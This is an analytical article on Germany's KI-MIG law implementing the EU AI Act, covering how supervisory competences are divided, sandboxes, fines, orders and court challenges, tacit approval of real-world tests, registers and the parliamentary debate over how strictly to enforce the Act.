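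The BfDI saw the judgment as proof of the data protection authorities' strong position. The DSK had cited it in October 2025 as the basis for cooperation, while also demanding a final say on data protection. Applied to the AI Act, the judgment supports part of that demand, because the Chamber could not treat data processing as lawful after the BfDI had found it unlawful. But a data protection authority cannot block the Chamber indefinitely by not deciding, and the Chamber still decides whether the system complies with the AI Act.

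Section 9(4) of the final law is much less specific than the Commissioner's proposal. It keeps the bill's general duty to involve data protection authorities, and lists them alongside the Federal Cartel Office and the authority for the cybersecurity of digital products. Under Section 9(2), authorities also tell each other which measures they are planning. The law sets no deadline for a response, does not provide for binding guidance and has no rule for disagreements. The duties from the *Meta* judgment fill some of these gaps, but officials have to derive them from case law. The Greens' motion included the Commissioner's proposal for binding guidance almost word for word, but the motion failed.

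### Data protection in the sandbox

The law divides responsibilities more clearly for regulatory sandboxes. Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data for certain AI systems in the public interest. Under § 13(2) of the KI-MIG, the Agency runs the sandbox, but the responsible data protection authority assesses whether the developer meets that article's data protection requirements. According to the BfDI, the bill's explanatory memorandum also gave data protection authorities the final decision on the data protection guidance that participants receive.

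The Commissioner welcomed these rules and asked for a similar clarification of Article 10(5), which lets developers of certain systems process especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. She considered Article 10(5) a data protection rule that she and her colleagues should interpret. The KI-MIG does not mention it.

The data protection authorities also wanted to run their own sandboxes. Section 13 allows other "competent national authorities" to run them, but the AI Act uses this term only for market surveillance and notifying authorities. The DSK feared that this would exclude its members and asked for clarification, because a sandbox under the Act has advantages that ordinary advice lacks. Developers who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from fines, and the sandbox's final report can help show that their system complies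 with the law.

The final text of § 13 does not contain the clarification. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the federal government confirmed that authorities appointed by the states under § 2(6) may set up sandboxes, and called this desirable. A state data protection authority can therefore run one if its state makes it the market surveillance authority. The Federal Commissioner has no such role under the KI-MIG. She already runs a data protection sandbox called ReguLab, but developers who test a system only there do not get the AI Act's protection from fines.

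## How strictly the AI Act should be enforced

All the supervisors in the KI-MIG enforce the same EU rules, and Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines. A company that sells or uses a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency rules, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving an authority false or misleading information. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

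Germany could not change the AI Act's maximum fines, but it could decide how to punish breaches that Article 99 does not cover, whether to fine public bodies, how quickly orders take effect and how many people to hire.

### Small fines for the remaining breaches

The AI Act also requires member states to set penalties for breaches of its other duties. Under § 15 of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the maximum fine for these breaches is €50,000. The breaches include denying an authority access to a system's logs, failing to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, and refusing people the explanation that Article 86 entitles them to.

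A bank with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for ignoring the instructions that came with its credit scoring system, but at most €50,000 for never assessing how the system affects its customers' fundamental rights. General German law halves that lower maximum for negligence, although an authority may exceed the limit to take away the profit from a breach.

The low ceiling also means that a developer that sends an authority nothing may risk only €50,000, while one that sends misleading documents risks €7.5 million or more. An authority could impose the higher fines for sending nothing only if it successfully argued that this also breaches the developer's duty to demonstrate compliance.

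Article 99(8) lets member states decide whether to fine public bodies, and § 17 exempts federal and state bodies from both levels of fines. There is a reasonable case for this, since a fine would mostly move money from one public budget to another. A company that sells an AI system to the police is still liable.

The law makes it harder for companies to escape fines by contesting them. When a company contests a fine under Article 99, the case passes to the public prosecutor, who can drop it only if the authority that imposed the fine agrees. The federal government justified this rule by citing the importance of the fines and the independence of market surveillance.

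### Orders and court challenges

Supervisors can inspect business premises unannounced during working hours and examine a system remotely through its programming interfaces.

A company that challenges an order to fix or withdraw its system can usually delay it, because in German administrative law an objection or lawsuit normally suspends an order while the case is pending. Under the few exceptions in § 11(7), BaFin's orders and orders on AI in medical devices and radio equipment take effect immediately, even if challenged. The Agency supervises radio equipment, so the exception covers its orders in that area. Its other orders and all of the Chamber's follow the general rule.

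BaFin could therefore stop a bank's credit scoring tool at once, while a lawsuit would suspend an Agency order against the same bank's recruitment tool until the case was decided. The Agency can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement, as the federal government pointed out. It then has to explain why enforcement cannot wait, and a court can restore the suspension.

The government said it made the exceptions so that orders under the AI Act would follow the same procedure as other orders for the same product, and because it considered public trust in financial markets especially fragile. How fast a supervisor can act therefore depends more on each sector's traditions than on the harm an AI system could do.

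### Tests approved by silence

Developers may test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox before the product goes on sale. They must first submit a plan to the responsible market surveillance authority. Under § 14, they have its approval if it does not answer within 30 days.

Most of this comes from Article 60 of the AI Act, which contains both the 30-day period and tacit approval, so it is less of a German favour to industry than it appears. Under the same article, a test still needs authorisation where national law does not provide for tacit approval, so Germany could have required explicit approval. The federal government explained its choice in a single sentence that refers to Article 60 and gives no further reason.

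Participants must still normally consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority may also inspect a test already under way. The risk is that an understaffed authority won't have time to read a plan, which then goes ahead as if it had been approved. Parliament extended § 14 to AI in products such as medical devices, following a change in the Digital Omnibus, so more of these plans will reach state inspectorates.

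### Limits on supervising the state

Since public bodies face no fines, supervisors have to rely on orders, and the law makes these harder to issue. Under § 9(3), a supervisor that finds a breach by a public body must, before acting, inform the authority that oversees that body and let it comment. The supervisor may skip this step in an emergency, but not if the body is a law enforcement authority. If the Chamber found that the Federal Police was using dangerously inaccurate face recognition, it would have to hear the interior ministry first, however urgent the case, and could only speed this up by setting a short deadline. The federal government wanted to prevent the supervisor and the higher authority from making contradictory decisions, but did not explain why the emergency exception should not apply to the police.

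Secrecy also limits enforcement, because supervisors generally may not collect data from public bodies if this would expose confidential sources or classified material. They may do so in individual cases where their work requires it, for example when there are concrete signs of a particularly serious breach.

The government cited Article 108 of the Basic Law, which protects the federal tax administration, to justify the finance ministry's right to approve action against federal tax and customs authorities. The Agency can still investigate without the ministry's consent, and the tax authorities must hand over data covered by tax secrecy if the Agency explains why it needs the data.

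The ministry takes over any case on which the two do not agree in time, so it can gain control by withholding its consent. It would then decide whether an authority under its own supervision had broken the law. The Bundesregierung pointed out that the AI Act requires the ministry to act independently and impartially in this role, but the KI-MIG has no mechanism to ensure this, such as a separate unit like the Chamber. Parliament extended the consent rule to the pension institution for public employees (VBL).

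**Face recognition in individual cases.** The police need prior approval from a court or an independent authority to scan faces in public in real time. The Chamber is excluded from these decisions, as it is from other individual cases. It can check whether the police kept the required records of a search, but not whether the search was lawful.

The government argued that courts already review these decisions and that a second review could produce contradictory results. This argument is convincing for a single search warrant, but a court that sees one case at a time is less likely to notice that a police force routinely misuses the same system. People who do not know that a camera scanned them will also not sue. The data protection authorities can still investigate such patterns under data protection law.

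### A secret register and a public one

Article 49(5) of the AI Act requires a national register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as software that helps control water or electricity supplies. The government's bill did not include one, so parliament added one in § 20. Developers must register these systems with the Agency before selling them or putting them into service, and federal bodies must register before using them. The Agency may share entries only with other supervisors, the European Commission and other bodies involved in enforcing the Act.

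The Act requires this register but does not require Germany to keep it secret. Secrecy still makes sense, because a list of the software that runs the country's waterworks would help an attacker.

The Greens wanted a different register, covering the whole federal administration. The government already runs a catalogue of its AI projects, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten. According to the Bundestag digital committee's report, the Greens proposed turning it into a binding public register that would show where federal bodies use AI, what exactly they use it for, and how this affects fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch has long campaigned for such public registers. Parliament did not adopt the proposal.

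### The arguments over light and strong enforcement

The governing parties presented their approach as practical help for companies. The CDU/CSU argued that supervision and innovation did not conflict, and that the coalition's amendments eased the burden on those least able to cope with bureaucracy. It also said the sandbox would help start-ups. The German AI association, which wanted legal certainty for companies, had similar priorities.

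A start-up that misclassifies its product in good faith probably needs advice more than a fine. But advice only helps when a company wants to comply, so it does little for a job applicant if the employer refuses to explain why its software rejected her.

The Greens considered the supervision too weak and under-resourced, and the Left wanted enough staff and expertise at every authority involved. In their motion, the Greens called for enough posts at the Agency, to be filled soon after the law took effect, but gave no number. They also called for an independent advisory board with its own office and budget, and for research money for the coordination centre. Some of their demands went beyond enforcement, including a ban on AI-based biometric identification in public places, whether live or from recordings.

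The Greens wanted binding deadlines for handling complaints and a way for people to follow their case. They also wanted the Agency to analyse complaints for patterns and publish the results regularly. The consumer federation vzbv and AlgorithmWatch had sent experts to the hearing in March, and the Greens said the coalition's late amendments did not go far enough in adopting the experts' advice.

Parliament did improve the bill slightly on this point. Section 8 now requires the Agency's complaints system to be accessible and easy to use, which the committee wanted for the benefit of consumers. However, the law contains no deadline, and the AI Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account in their work. If the Agency forwards a complaint, the person who made it has no right under the KI-MIG to learn the outcome. The analysis the Greens wanted would be feasible, because the other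 market surveillance authorities must send the Agency a copy of each complaint they handle themselves.

### The AfD's figures

The AfD opposed the law for the opposite reason. It spoke of a bloated bureaucracy costing an extra €49 million a year, with 43 new posts at the Agency and responsibility spread over six federal and sixteen state authorities.

Both main figures match the bill, but they measure different things. The Bundesregierung put the extra annual cost at €48,997,000 for the entire public administration, and about two thirds of this falls on the states and municipalities. The Agency needs about €13.5 million a year until 2028, according to a separate budget calculation:

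| Agency's costs per year, 2026 to 2028 | € million |
|---|---|
| Staff | 3.7 |
| Staff-related expenses and overheads | 2.6 |
| Running costs, including IT and the sandbox | 6.3 |
| One-off costs, spread over three years | 1.0 |

The roughly 33 specialists among the Agency's new staff have to handle complaints, inspections, advice, coordination and the sandbox. The bill also provides for about 30 posts at other federal bodies, including 13 at the Federal Office for Information Security and eight at ZITiS, which develops technology for the security authorities. Not all of the six federal bodies listed in the bill's budget section have a supervisory role.

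The AfD has a point about fragmentation, which the Bundesrat also criticised. But the AI Act requires Germany to have properly equipped supervisors, so even a simpler structure would have cost money. The duties that burden companies also come from the Act, so rejecting the KI-MIG would not have removed them.

### What applies after the Digital Omnibus

For now, supervisors can enforce only part of the AI Act. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing generative systems a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output. It also postponed the main high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply. The European Commission,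 not the Agency, supervises the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

The Chamber is responsible only for high-risk systems, so it has little to enforce before December 2027. Most of the fines in § 15 also concern high-risk systems and will not apply until then. That section still refers to the 13 June 2024 version of the AI Act, and parliament may have to update it where the Omnibus changed the duties it lists.

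The delay also weakens the reviews that parliament added. The first is due by the end of January 2028, about eight weeks after the duties for Annex III systems start to apply. It can examine how well the authorities cooperate, but it will have little evidence of how they supervise recruitment software or police systems. The second, due in July 2029, will have more. It must consider whether enforcement is effective, innovation-friendly and light on bureaucracy, and take account of the views of companies, consumer organisations and the authorities, including on their staffing. The protection of fundamental rights is not among the criteria listed in § 19.

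### The Agency's first tasks

When the Bundesnetzagentur took over its new tasks on 29 July 2026, its president, Klaus Müller, called the agency an "enabler" and promised to protect basic rights as well as promote innovation. Its AI Service Desk was already advising companies and authorities, with an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level.

The sandbox was not yet running. The AI Act had originally required every member state to have one running by 2 August 2026, four days later, but the Omnibus extended the deadline. The German government budgeted only for regulatory guidance in the sandbox, so the Agency is unlikely to provide participants with computing power or data. The government plans to revise its cost estimate after a first phase that lasts until 2030.

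The KI-MIG does not require the Agency to publish how many complaints it receives, how many systems it inspects or how many posts it has filled. The Chamber's yearly report to parliament covers only the Chamber's own work, and the Greens' proposal for a separate government report on enforcement and staffing failed. The coalition instead proposed a resolution asking the Agency to develop performance measures, but only for its advice. The resolution would also have the Bundestag's digital committee discuss the law twice a year with experts from public authorities, business, research and civil society, and committee members could use those meetings to ask for figures on complaints, inspections and staffing.
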